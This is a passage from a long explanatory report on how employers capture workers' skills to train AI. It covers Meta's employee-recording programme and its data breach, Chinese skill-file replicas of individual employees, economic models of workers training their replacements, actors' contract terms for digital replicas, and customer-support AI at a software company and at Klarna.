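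To Vima reported that employees put up flyers in meeting rooms and bathrooms and on vending machines, asking colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The flyers advertised a petition, whose text reasonableklout posted as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petitioners demanded that Meta stop collecting this data from staff, contractors and interns to train AI. They warned of a breach and objected that executives had a selective opt-out, that the software would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information, and that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review. Bosworth had told staff that the project had passed one.

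heise online's *After protests* describes employees who resisted more directly. Some repeatedly ignored the software's request for consent, and others found a way to switch it off in their device settings. Employees also complained because the program drained laptop batteries and in some cases used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

In June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI unit, offered a compromise. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and could apply for a full exemption, though he didn't say who would qualify. An employee who remembered to pause could keep a medical bill out of the recording, but pausing wouldn't help when a private message arrived unexpectedly. The petitioners kept asking Meta to scrap the programme.

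The breach came within weeks. Meta had said that only a few engineers could reach the raw data, but on 18 June, according to Kasriel's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* in eWeek, the company discovered that others could too. It closed the gap within four hours, but the fix didn't last. The security notice that WIRED saw referred to 45,000 database tables open to anyone inside Meta, which included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. One employee also reported finding personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the event a 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

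Meta announced a pause to MCI on 22 June, The Next Web reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it had not cancelled the programme permanently and indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. By then more than 1,800 people had signed the petition.

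Twenty-six employees who had taken medical, parental or family leave sued Meta in July. They allege that it used keystroke and activity data, among other measures, to choose people for the layoffs, and that someone on leave couldn't accumulate the scores that would have protected them. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, quote Meta's reply that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, make such decisions. The plaintiffs also allege that MCI captured voice, video and location data in some cases, according to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. Meta promised at the launch to use MCI data only to train models. But recordings detailed enough to teach an agent someone's job could also be used to rank that person against colleagues, and employees have only Meta's word that it won't do this.

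### What each method can capture

| | Skill file from one person | Recordings of many people |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Chats, documents, code | Clicks, keystrokes, screens, messages |
| Captures well | Stated rules, local facts, reasons given in writing | Routine steps that nobody writes down |
| Tends to miss | Whatever the person never wrote | Unspoken reasons, and work away from the screen |
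| Where the result is kept | A text file that people can read and delete | The model's weights, if the company trains on the data |
| Evidence that it works | A participant's estimate of 90%, a colleague's "a bit dumb" | Meta has given none |

Recording captures some tacit knowledge that documents leave out. Hardly anyone writes down that they check the total before they press "Submit", but a recording shows the pointer moving there every time. Recordings capture judgement much less well. If a lawyer looks at a contract for ten minutes and then types "no", the software records the pause and the answer but not her reason, which she may give later in an email or on the phone.

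Recording many employees helps a model learn common habits but can hide rare ones. Suppose 5,000 people fill in the same form and one of them has a trick that avoids a costly error. A model that learns to predict the usual next click will mostly learn what the other 4,999 do. A skill file made from that one person's work could state the trick in its first line. Zuckerberg's preference for clever staff over contractors may raise the average quality of the examples, but the developer still has to find the best ones.

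The two methods would also affect different people. The Shandong replica stands in for one HR specialist at one company, and much of what it copied from her would be useless elsewhere. Any firm that paid for it could use a model that had learned office work from Meta's employees, so people who had never worked at Meta would compete with it.

Platformer compared MCI with Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers with a stopwatch and breaking their skill into small motions that managers could assign to lower-paid workers. The comparison fits Meta's method better than China's. Taylor's managers wanted the motions and cared little who performed them, whereas colleague.skill is meant to preserve the individual, including how she turns down a request.

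People can also read a skill file, so Mei could look through hers, object to a rule that misrepresents her and ask the firm to delete it. If Meta trained a model on her clicks, she would have nothing comparable to read, and deleting the recordings afterwards wouldn't remove what the model had learned.

### Who owns what an employee knows

Chinese lawyers have mostly treated this as a privacy question. Fu Jian, the director of a law firm in Henan, told reporters that chat records, work emails and personal work habits all count as personal information under Chinese law, and that training an AI on them without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison. According to the summary of Caixin's story, Song Xiaoran, a partner at a Beijing firm, similarly holds that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal personnel management and needs their explicit authorisation, and that they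 can restrict its use after they resign. On this view the Shandong company was right to get the specialist's agreement, though an employee may not feel free to refuse a manager who asks.

Privacy law is poorly suited to protecting the skill captured in employees' data. Meta told staff that it would separate the MCI data from details that identified them, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. That gives some protection against curious colleagues, but the data still contains the employee's skill. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that an employee's chat exists for work communication, and that feeding it to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose under European law. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa pointed out that in the United States there is no federal limit on worker surveillance, and that state laws require at most that employers inform people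 in broad terms.

*When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026), an essay in Internet Policy Review, describes three gaps in the rules. The first is ownership. Data protection law covers information about a person and copyright covers works that a person wrote, but a way of judging things is neither. Mei's comment on a piece of code is a document, but the rule that a language model infers from 31 such comments is harder to classify, and she may have learned half of it from the firm's own training. Chen Tianhao, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, thinks tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the individual but says China probably needs new regulations to set the boundaries.

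The second gap Qian and Yu identify is that a firm can keep using a former employee's skill file for years, while she often has no right to refuse and no share of the earnings from it. They suggest that governments set the framework while companies, unions and workers negotiate how firms use such files and who benefits.

The third is responsibility. The HR replica might tell a pregnant employee that she is entitled to less leave than the law gives her. Colleagues may attribute the answer to the departed specialist, who can't see or correct it. The company chose to deploy the replica, a developer wrote the software, and another firm trained the underlying model. In addition to general liability law, Qian and Yu want a record of who designed, deployed and profited from each skill, so that an injured person can trace the error.

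Officials have so far addressed only peripheral parts of this practice. Qian and Yu cite a Chinese draft regulation on "digital human" services that divides duties among technology providers, service providers, users and distribution platforms. Users would share responsibility for disclosing identity, reviewing content and responding to risks. The draft might help regulate a talking likeness of a dead celebrity, but it is less clear that it would apply to a text file used to review code.

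A court in Hangzhou ruled that a company couldn't use AI's efficiency to justify cutting a worker's pay by 40% and then dismissing him, according to the summary of Caixin's story. It awarded him 261,000 yuan, about $38,300. The ruling helps workers whose employers want to replace them while they are still on the payroll. It gives no claim on their replicas to the Baidu engineer and the HR specialist, who had already decided to leave.

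## Payment for being copied, in economic models and in actors' contracts

An employer usually gets a better copy of an expert if the expert helps to make it. The tool that blurs skill files in China and the petition at Meta suggest that many employees won't help for nothing. Two recent economic models work out what a firm would have to offer them. Screen actors in the United States already have contract terms that set when a studio may use a digital replica (a computer-made likeness of a performer's voice, face or performance) and what it has to pay.

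### A worker who trains her own twin

*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker whose manager offers her an AI system. She can train it to work the way she does, for example by rating its answers or giving it samples of her writing. The manager sees how much she has trained it, then either dismisses her and uses the AI alone or offers her a contract.

He can see whether a piece of work turned out well, but not how hard she tried. He can't fine her for a bad result either, so he pays a bonus for a good one and nothing for a bad one. Let p1 be the chance of a good result if she makes an effort, p0 the chance if she leaves the job to the AI, and c what the effort costs her in time and trouble. If she works, she can expect p1 × bonus − c. If she coasts, she can still expect p0 × bonus, because the AI sometimes succeeds by itself. The smallest bonus that makes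 effort worthwhile is therefore c / (p1 − p0). On average this pays her more than her effort costs, and the difference is her worker rent, which is what the job is worth to her above her next best option:

rent = c × p0 / (p1 − p0)

The manager keeps her only if her effort adds at least as much value as her pay costs him. If a good result is worth V more to him than a bad one, the condition is:

(p1 − p0) × V ≥ c × p1 / (p1 − p0)

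Suppose she illustrates book covers. Her effort on each costs her $10, and a good cover is worth $100 to the publisher while a bad one is worth nothing.

| State of the AI | p1 | p0 | Bonus for a good cover | Her rent | Publisher's gain with her | Publisher's gain with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.30 | $20.00 | $6.00 | $64.00 | $30.00 |
| Partly trained | 0.85 | 0.50 | $28.57 | $14.29 | $60.71 | $50.00 |
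| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.60 | $40.00 | $24.00 if he kept her | $51.00 | $60.00 |

Partial training more than doubles her rent, because a better AI makes coasting more tempting and the publisher has to offer a bigger bonus to get her to work. With full training, the bonus would have to be $40, and the publisher would do better to dismiss her. An illustrator who foresaw this would stop training the AI when p0 was just under 0.56, where her rent is about $19.

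The publisher has reason to be wary too, because his gain falls from $64 to $60.71 when she partly trains the AI. If he foresaw that, he wouldn't offer it to her. Both gain if the training also makes her own work much better. With p1 at 0.95 and p0 at 0.50, for example, her rent is $11.11 and he makes $73.89.

Training costs nothing in this model, so more training would always increase their combined gain. She limits it because of how they divide that gain.

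### Which tasks a worker would teach

Wu and Sundararajan sort tasks by two properties. A task is editable if the worker can easily correct the AI's output, and verifiable if the manager can judge that output without the worker.

Editing the AI's output saves her effort but also weakens her case for high pay. If partial training cut the cost of her effort from $10 to $4, her rent would be $5.71, slightly less than with no training at all. Low verifiability also lowers her rent. If the AI were useful only in her hands, training might raise p1 to 0.90 and leave p0 at 0.30, and her rent would drop to $5. The model therefore predicts that workers will be most willing to train an AI when its output is hard to edit and easy to check. The paper puts art and software maintenance in that group.

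The paper also gives the example of an investment banking analyst who would be more willing to improve an AI if the bank still needed her to vouch for the result. That is plausible, but it fits the model badly. The paper classes financial modelling as easy to edit and hard to verify, and in the model a worker with such a task doesn't train the AI.

The stakes also affect whether she keeps her job. If a good cover were worth $1,000, the publisher would keep her even with the fully trained AI, and she would earn the $24. This is why the paper predicts that surgeons' jobs will be safer than those of people who draw decorative pictures for blog posts.

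A short-sighted worker can make an expensive mistake by training the AI that replaces her. In a two-period version of the model, the manager sets the first period's bonus before the worker trains the AI. Suppose the illustrator's contract promises $20 for a good cover. Once she has fully trained the AI, she can expect $12 from coasting, twice the $6 she used to make, and only $7 from working, so she coasts. In the next period, the publisher also decides to rely on the AI and dismisses her. If he had foreseen this, he would have offered no bonus even in the first period.

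An AI that nobody keeps training may get worse as products and customers change. Wu and Sundararajan show that a manager might then rehire the worker for one period to retrain the AI, dismiss her again and repeat the cycle. Ford did something similar when it rehired veteran engineers because its automated quality systems were doing badly. According to the Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Ford wanted the engineers to train the systems rather than replace them.

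### Why dismissal is a weak threat

The illustrator trains her AI before she has a contract, but at most firms an AI would learn from people who already have jobs. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models that case. It starts from a 1984 theory by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which firms pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere so that they would be worse off if they lost the job.

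A simple example shows how training an AI upsets this. Suppose an insurance claims handler dislikes a month of real effort as much as losing $1,000, and his employer catches and dismisses 10% of slackers each month. He will work only if the job is worth at least $10,000 more to him than unemployment, because a 10% chance of losing $10,000 offsets the $1,000 worth of effort he would avoid by slacking.

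Now the employer installs an AI that learns from his work. Each month that he cooperates, there is a 5% chance that the AI will be ready and his job will end. If he slacks, the AI learns nothing, and he faces only the 10% chance of dismissal. Slacking now adds 5 percentage points to his risk of losing the job instead of 10, so the job has to be worth $20,000 to him to keep him working. While he has the job, he is better off than he would be without the AI.

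His third choice, which Gans and Landry call obstruction, is to process just as many claims but keep the AI from learning, for example by settling the difficult ones over an unrecorded phone line. If the employer catches only 3% of obstructors a month, obstruction is safer than cooperation. Higher wages don't solve this, because they raise the value of the job he could lose either way. The employer has to slow the training until the monthly chance of finishing it is no more than 3%. It may choose to train even more slowly, since beyond some speed his rent rises faster than the total gain from the AI.

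In the model, an AI that learns slowly can create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because the worker is also building an asset for the firm. An AI that learns quickly can eliminate a job without ever automating it, because if the firm isn't willing to pay the higher wage, it hires nobody and the AI has no one to learn from.

### A bonus for finishing the job

Gans and Landry's remedy is a completion bonus, which the worker receives when the AI is ready. If the claims handler's job is worth $10,000 to him, the promise of a $10,000 bonus makes up for losing it when the training ends. He still risks dismissal if he slacks or obstructs the training. The employer can therefore return to its old wage and train the AI as fast as the technology allows. The handler no longer gains from the AI, but he is not worse off because of it.

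This works only if he believes the promise. Once the AI can do his job, the employer saves $10,000 by saying that his help didn't complete the AI's training. There may be no obvious day on which the AI became ready, and the employer could credit records from other staff instead. The two sides could agree on a test in advance, such as whether the AI settles 95% of a fixed set of old claims correctly, but the employer would probably still decide when to run it.

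Some evidence supports parts of the model. In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, cited by Gans and Landry, 91% of full-time American workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records about their work. The most common choices were talking off the record and writing less detailed documentation, neither of which has to reduce output. The survey shows that workers know how to obstruct this recording, but it doesn't measure how many do so.

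Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) is an imperfect source for that number because its definition of sabotage includes pasting company information into public chatbots. Of those who admitted to sabotage, 30% gave fear of losing their job to AI as their main reason, which is fewer than one in ten workers overall.

Pay during training is harder to study. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links surveys of firms' AI use to tax records of wages. Workers in jobs exposed to AI gained on average compared with other workers, particularly where firms developed AI in-house. Gans and Landry would expect such gains while systems are still learning, though they think wages could then fall for the workers who remain. However, the surveys linked so far cover 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much of the work in these jobs, and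 firms that build their own AI may pay well for other reasons.

### Colleagues and hired experts

Both models have one worker and one AI system, but a firm can run as many copies of a finished AI as it likes. If 1,000 people handle claims and one trains the AI, a $10,000 bonus compensates the trainer, but the other 999 get nothing. The firm can also choose its trainer, so colleagues may undercut each other, much as Hanson's contract lawyers did when a few agreed to be copied.

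Cullen and colleagues examine this problem by looking at who owns the data about workers' jobs. Workers in their survey preferred that each person own the data about their own work. In the model, individual ownership stops workers from withholding what they know, but each worker's data also strengthens the firm's position against the others, and all of them can end up worse off. If workers own the data collectively, they still share their knowledge and they receive part of the gains, which is an argument for negotiating through a union.

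A firm may not need its own staff to train AI models, because companies such as Mercor hire professionals to train them for other firms. Mercor, which is three years old, pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day, or around $130 each, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). It has advertised for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a doctor with primary care experience in Rwanda. Handshake, a rival, had annualised revenue of over $1 billion by April 2026, up from $550 million at the start of the year.

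If outsiders can teach an AI everything the claims handler knows, his position is much weaker. His job is equally likely to end whether he cooperates, obstructs or slacks. The threat of dismissal returns to full strength, his rent goes back to $10,000 and the employer has no reason to promise a completion bonus. The contractors who teach the AI don't have a strong position either. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, said her corrections became unnecessary within about a week. Each contractor is paid for the hours worked, but the model that learns from them may compete with everyone in the profession.

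Hired experts can replace staff only where the skill is the same from one firm to the next. The investment firm Bridgewater tested leading AI models on a routine task for its professionals, picking out relevant information from news stories and financial documents. The Straits Times reports that the models were right only about half the time and that better instructions didn't help. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to train a smaller model, which reached about 85% accuracy. Outside experts wouldn't have had Bridgewater's data or known its preferences, though the test doesn't show how well they would have done. Mercor is trying to make up for outsiders' lack of firm-specific knowledge by acquiring Deeptune, which builds simulated workplace software, and by having people play clients and employees.

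Wu and Sundararajan also give the manager only two choices, to pay for high effort or to dismiss the worker. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, add a third. In their model, AI makes satisfactory work much easier, so firms must pay more to get high effort. A firm may respond by replacing a demanding, well-paid job with an easy, badly paid one, even if the good job creates more total value. The publisher might keep someone on low pay to choose among the AI's covers. An illustrator who stopped training the AI just short of the point where she would be dismissed could then still lose most of her rent.

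### What actors won in 2023

SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Its members ratified the resulting film and television contracts on 5 December with 78% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

The contracts require a producer to get an actor's consent before using a replica of her in scenes she didn't perform. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that the producer has to give a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", and she has to sign or initial that part separately. The producer can't ask for blanket consent to future projects, though it can ask for consent to a whole trilogy if it is employing her on all three films. Consent given in life continues after her death. If she never gave it, the producer has to ask her estate or the union.

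Pay for a replica in the same film depends on how long the actor would have worked in person. If she earns $3,000 a day and the producer estimates in good faith that the replica's scenes would have taken her four days, she gets $12,000, even if a computer produces them in an afternoon. She also gets any residuals (payments for repeat showings of a film or programme) that she would have earned by performing. Using the replica therefore doesn't reduce her fee, although it may save the producer money on sets, travel and scheduling.

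This promise is easier to enforce than a completion bonus because the actor can watch the film and see whether she is in it. Nobody has to decide when the replica was finished or who taught it. The main weakness is that the producer estimates the number of days.

Some actors get no extra money for their replica's work. An actor with a major role in an hour-long television programme gets none if her fee already covers the additional days. Actors on certain flat-fee deals get none when the replica is used in the same film. Background actors get no separate fee when their replica stays in the background of the film it was made for, but the producer still has to hire the number of human extras that the contract covers and can't count replicas towards it.

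Actors can also face pressure to consent. In its answers to members' questions, SAG-AFTRA confirmed that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star can probably say no and keep the part, but an unknown actor would seriously risk losing it.

### Later contracts for games, commercials and film

Video game actors also went on strike, for 320 days. In July 2025 they approved a new agreement with 95% of the vote, according to Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The agreement requires separate, written and reasonably specific consent to a replica, with limited exceptions, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement*.

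Replicas are harder to price in games than in films. A film contains a fixed number of scenes, but a game character with a replica voice could improvise lines for a million players at once, so it makes little sense to base pay on the days an actor would have worked. The video game agreement sets minimum rates for replicas made from performances under the union's contracts and covers "real-time generation", such as a chatbot that speaks in an actor's voice, separately, according to ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*.

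In commercials, using an actor's replica can cost more than hiring the actor. According to SAG-AFTRA, a deal its board approved in 2025 requires advertisers that use a replica to generate a performance to pay one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual payments for running the advertisement.

New film and television contracts replaced the 2023 terms on 1 July 2026 and run until the end of June 2030. Over 91% of the votes cast were in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). The largest changes for replicas concern pay for those made without the actor's participation and the rules that apply during a strike.

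| | Film and television, 2023 | Video games, 2025 | Film and television, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a replica made independently of the actor's work on the production | Negotiable, with no minimum | Negotiable | At least the union's daily minimum, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Use of a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Actor can suspend consent for new material | Banned if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

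The strike rule matters because a strike works by withholding labour, and an actor on strike has little bargaining power if her replica can finish the film. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* that the 2023 rule wouldn't prevent an effective strike, but the union still secured the ban in 2026.

Other changes close gaps opened by better technology. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning anyone, and such a replica carries the same protections as a scanned one, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent, but they will need consent for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses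 it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing.

### Performers who resemble nobody

Studios can also use synthetic performers instead of actors or their replicas. These are AI-generated characters that look like real people but not like anyone in particular. The best-known is Tilly Norwood. Nobody can demand a fee for her face, so synthetic performers become more attractive as replicas get more expensive.

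SAG-AFTRA considered proposing that producers who use a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human would have earned for the role. Two studio sources called this "Tilly Tax" a nonstarter, TheWrap reported in *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Instead, the studios agreed in 2026 that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must first notify the union and bargain, and they must show that a replica of a real actor couldn't do as well. If they break these terms, an arbitrator can award more than a human's fee for the part.

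The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios, as will the month or so that he expects a dispute to take. A delay that long is expensive for a film that has already booked stages and crew. It would be less of a deterrent to a producer who wanted to use synthetics in twenty films and could learn where the limit was by winning one case.

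### Why a face is easier to own than know-how

Since the start of 2025, laws in California and New York have given some protection even to people without a union. California's Assembly Bill 2602 applies to contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union contract covering them. New York's law is very similar. Neither law sets a price, and both concern a person's voice or likeness, so they don't cover a text-only skill file that reviews code as Mei would.

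Viewers can recognise an actor's face, and no other actor can supply it. Know-how rarely identifies one person in this way. A stranger working for Mercor may also know the claims handler's best rule, and when an AI applies that rule to a claim, nothing in the letter to the customer shows that the rule came from the handler.

Even the actors' contracts protect appearance much better than skill. Under the 2023 terms, a producer who asks an AI for a character with one named actor's eyes and another's nose needs both actors' consent. But if a studio is paid to let an outside company train a publicly available AI on its performances, the 2026 terms require the studio only to tell the union and, on request, discuss the licence and any payment. That AI could learn how thousands of actors deliver a joke without reproducing any of their faces. The 2025 commercials deal, however, bans training on performers'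 data without their consent.

Sundararajan argued in the Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* that people need some ownership of the "blueprint" of their talent or expertise. In a later paper, Wu and Sundararajan suggest giving workers a share of the intellectual property in the AI they help to train, but admit that establishing who contributed what may be difficult and costly. This seems manageable for a skill file, since a firm can log each time an agent opens Mei's file and pay her a fee. If the firm trains a model's weights on the records of 5,000 employees, it has no such log and might have to pay them as a group.

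## Customer support, where AI spreads the skill of the best agents

Developers have trained AI on the work of customer support staff for longer than on that of most other occupations. Companies routinely keep their support chats and log how each one ended, so developers can see which replies solved the customer's problem. The industry calls these staff "agents", but "support workers" avoids confusion with AI agents.

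### An assistant trained on the best conversations

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers for a large software company. Most were in the Philippines, and they answered typed questions from small businesses in the United States about payroll, taxes or lost passwords. A chat took about 40 minutes, and workers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

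In late 2020 the company began giving these workers an AI assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model years older than today's. Its developer had trained it further on past chats, each labelled with how long it took, whether it solved the problem and whether the company rated the worker as a top performer. If a customer couldn't log in, the assistant might suggest a friendly opening and a question about the caps lock key. It could also link to a technical document. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and workers followed 38% of them on average. A person still decided what to send, so the assistant was not fully an AI worker.

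The slow rollout made it possible to measure the assistant's effect, because people with the same job in the same office got it months apart. The rollout was slow because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, the company had bought a limited number of licences, and managers avoided training a whole team at once to keep customers from waiting. About 5% of an average team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021.

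Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in workers' results after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it. Suppose Ana goes from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.5 after she gets the assistant, while Ben goes from 2.0 to 2.2 without it. Ben's improvement might come from a quiet season or a better manual, so the researchers would attribute only 0.3 of Ana's 0.5 gain to the assistant.

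The workers who got the assistant were already faster than the rest, so the gain looked like 24% before adjusting for differences between individuals. After the adjustment, it was 15%, or 0.30 more problems resolved an hour on a base of 1.97. Customers' satisfaction ratings hardly changed.

Managers chose which workers got the assistant first, so they might have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. But the company had run a small pilot in which it assigned the assistant at random, and the 22 workers who received it made similar gains.

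### Novices gained most

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Less experienced workers also gained more. New workers started at about 1.8 problems an hour. Those with the assistant reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5.

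The best workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These workers may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better answers themselves. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customers' ratings also fell for the workers who had started with the highest ratings, and rose most for those who had started with the lowest.

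If the assistant was passing on the top performers' methods, weaker workers should have started to write like them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar two sets of chats were in meaning and style, from 0 to 1. The strongest and weakest workers' chats scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That is a substantial change, given that a strong worker's own chats from before and after the rollout scored only 0.67. The weakest workers' writing also changed more than the strongest workers' did. Changes in what customers asked about could explain part of this, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

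When software failures interrupted the assistant for a few hours, people who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only one month were barely faster. The lasting gain appeared among workers who had followed its advice closely from the start, which suggests that they had learned from it. However, failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

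The assistant also helped most with problems a worker had rarely seen. It cut the length of those chats by 15%, compared with 10% for the problems the worker knew best. A worker may see only one question a year about wages withheld for child support, but the company's records contain many such chats.

None of this isolates what the top performers contributed, because the assistant also had the general knowledge of a GPT model and links to the company's manuals. To measure the value of the best workers' chats, the developer would have had to train a second version without those chats and give it to a similar group.

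### What the top performers received

The top performers supplied many of the examples the assistant learned from and got little in return. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe no payment to these workers for the use of their chats, though the researchers had no data on individual pay. Performance bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay, and the company usually based them on speed and the share of problems solved. The assistant helped novices reach the targets for these bonuses, but it did not raise the top workers' overall productivity.

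Even the novices' extra bonuses might not last. Managers said it was common to raise bonus targets when too many people met them. If a company instead paid bonuses for outperforming colleagues, a top performer could lose money by helping to train the assistant.

Customers also became noticeably politer and asked for a manager about a quarter less often, and fewer new workers quit. Customers' treatment of the best and most experienced staff improved the least.

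The company also risks damaging its own source of expertise. Top workers followed more suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop finding new answers, the next version of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from. The study did not find this happening during the months it covered. Still, the risk gives a company a practical reason to pay for good examples, in addition to the question of fairness that WIRED raised, according to MIT News.

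### Klarna's 700 workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, used AI to answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time staff, according to the announcement reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries and resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. According to Fortune (2024), the company expected a $40 million financial improvement.

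These are Klarna's own statements, and it published no comparison of similar customers with and without the assistant. Suppose a person takes three minutes to answer a question about a due date and 27 to handle a disputed payment. If the assistant handles mostly due-date questions, its average time will be far below the old average, even if it saves only a minute on each one.

The staff figure is even harder to interpret. According to OODA Loop, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in August 2025 that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, equal to the work of about 800 people. That is about 1,625 errands per person a month, compared with about 3,290 conversations per person in Klarna's 2024 figures. At the 2024 rate, 1.3 million would be the work of only about 400 people. One errand may take several conversations, or the assistant may have moved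 on to longer problems, but either way Klarna's headcounts aren't a consistent measure of the assistant's work.

Klarna had laid off workers and paused hiring when it introduced the assistant. According to Outsource Accelerator, Siemiatkowski admitted to Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began to recruit people who would answer customers remotely and choose their own hours, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski promised customers that they could always speak to a human.

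A Klarna spokesperson, quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*, called this "a small test" that would complement the AI assistant, though many reports treated it as a retreat from AI. The company's longer-term plan supports the spokesperson's account, because the new recruits were meant to replace thousands of outsourced support workers. The return of human service therefore threatened the jobs of people employed by Klarna's contractors, while the AI kept its share of the chats.

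In November 2025 Siemiatkowski raised the claim to 853 full-time staff and $60 million saved, CX Dive reported. The same article quotes Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester as saying that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the company still put the figure at more than 850, and describes a service where AI answers the easy questions and people provide "VIP" support. ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* criticised the prospect of customers paying extra to reach a person. Klarna's (2026) financial highlights, published in November, list a 12% rise in revenue and a net loss of $65 million, but no figure for customer support.

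### Which part of the job disappears

The software company's assistant helped people with the hard part of support work, while Klarna's took over much of the easy part. This difference could determine what happens to pay, according to the theory in Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025). A job is a bundle of tasks, some of which require training and some of which almost anyone can do. The worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't.

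If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the work that remains is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify, and the newcomers push pay down. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two American office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
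| Work that computers took over | Filing, basic arithmetic | Tracking stock, calculating prices |
| Work that was left | Difficult reconciliations, solving problems | Counting and stocking |
| Number employed | 1.62 million, falling to 1.11 million | 538,000, rising to 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07, rising to $18.17 | $14.30, falling to $12.43 |

Other forces also affected these two jobs. Online shopping would probably have created warehouse work anyway, and Autor and Thompson accept that companies may have needed fewer accounting clerks simply because each got more done. But they found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They estimated how much expertise a task requires by measuring how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Where a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a large but not extreme change), pay rose by 18%.

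The theory predicts that an assistant like the software company's would lower the pay of experienced support staff. With the assistant, a novice can solve as many problems after two months as an unassisted colleague can after six, which makes the novice a cheap substitute for that colleague. In MIT Sloan, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. They once needed to know the streets, but satellite navigation brought in many more drivers at lower wages.

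A chatbot that handles routine questions should have the opposite effect on pay. The remaining staff deal with disputed payments and angry customers, so the company needs people who are good at both. In a Gartner survey cited by eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents*, 85% of service leaders were expanding the responsibilities of their human staff.

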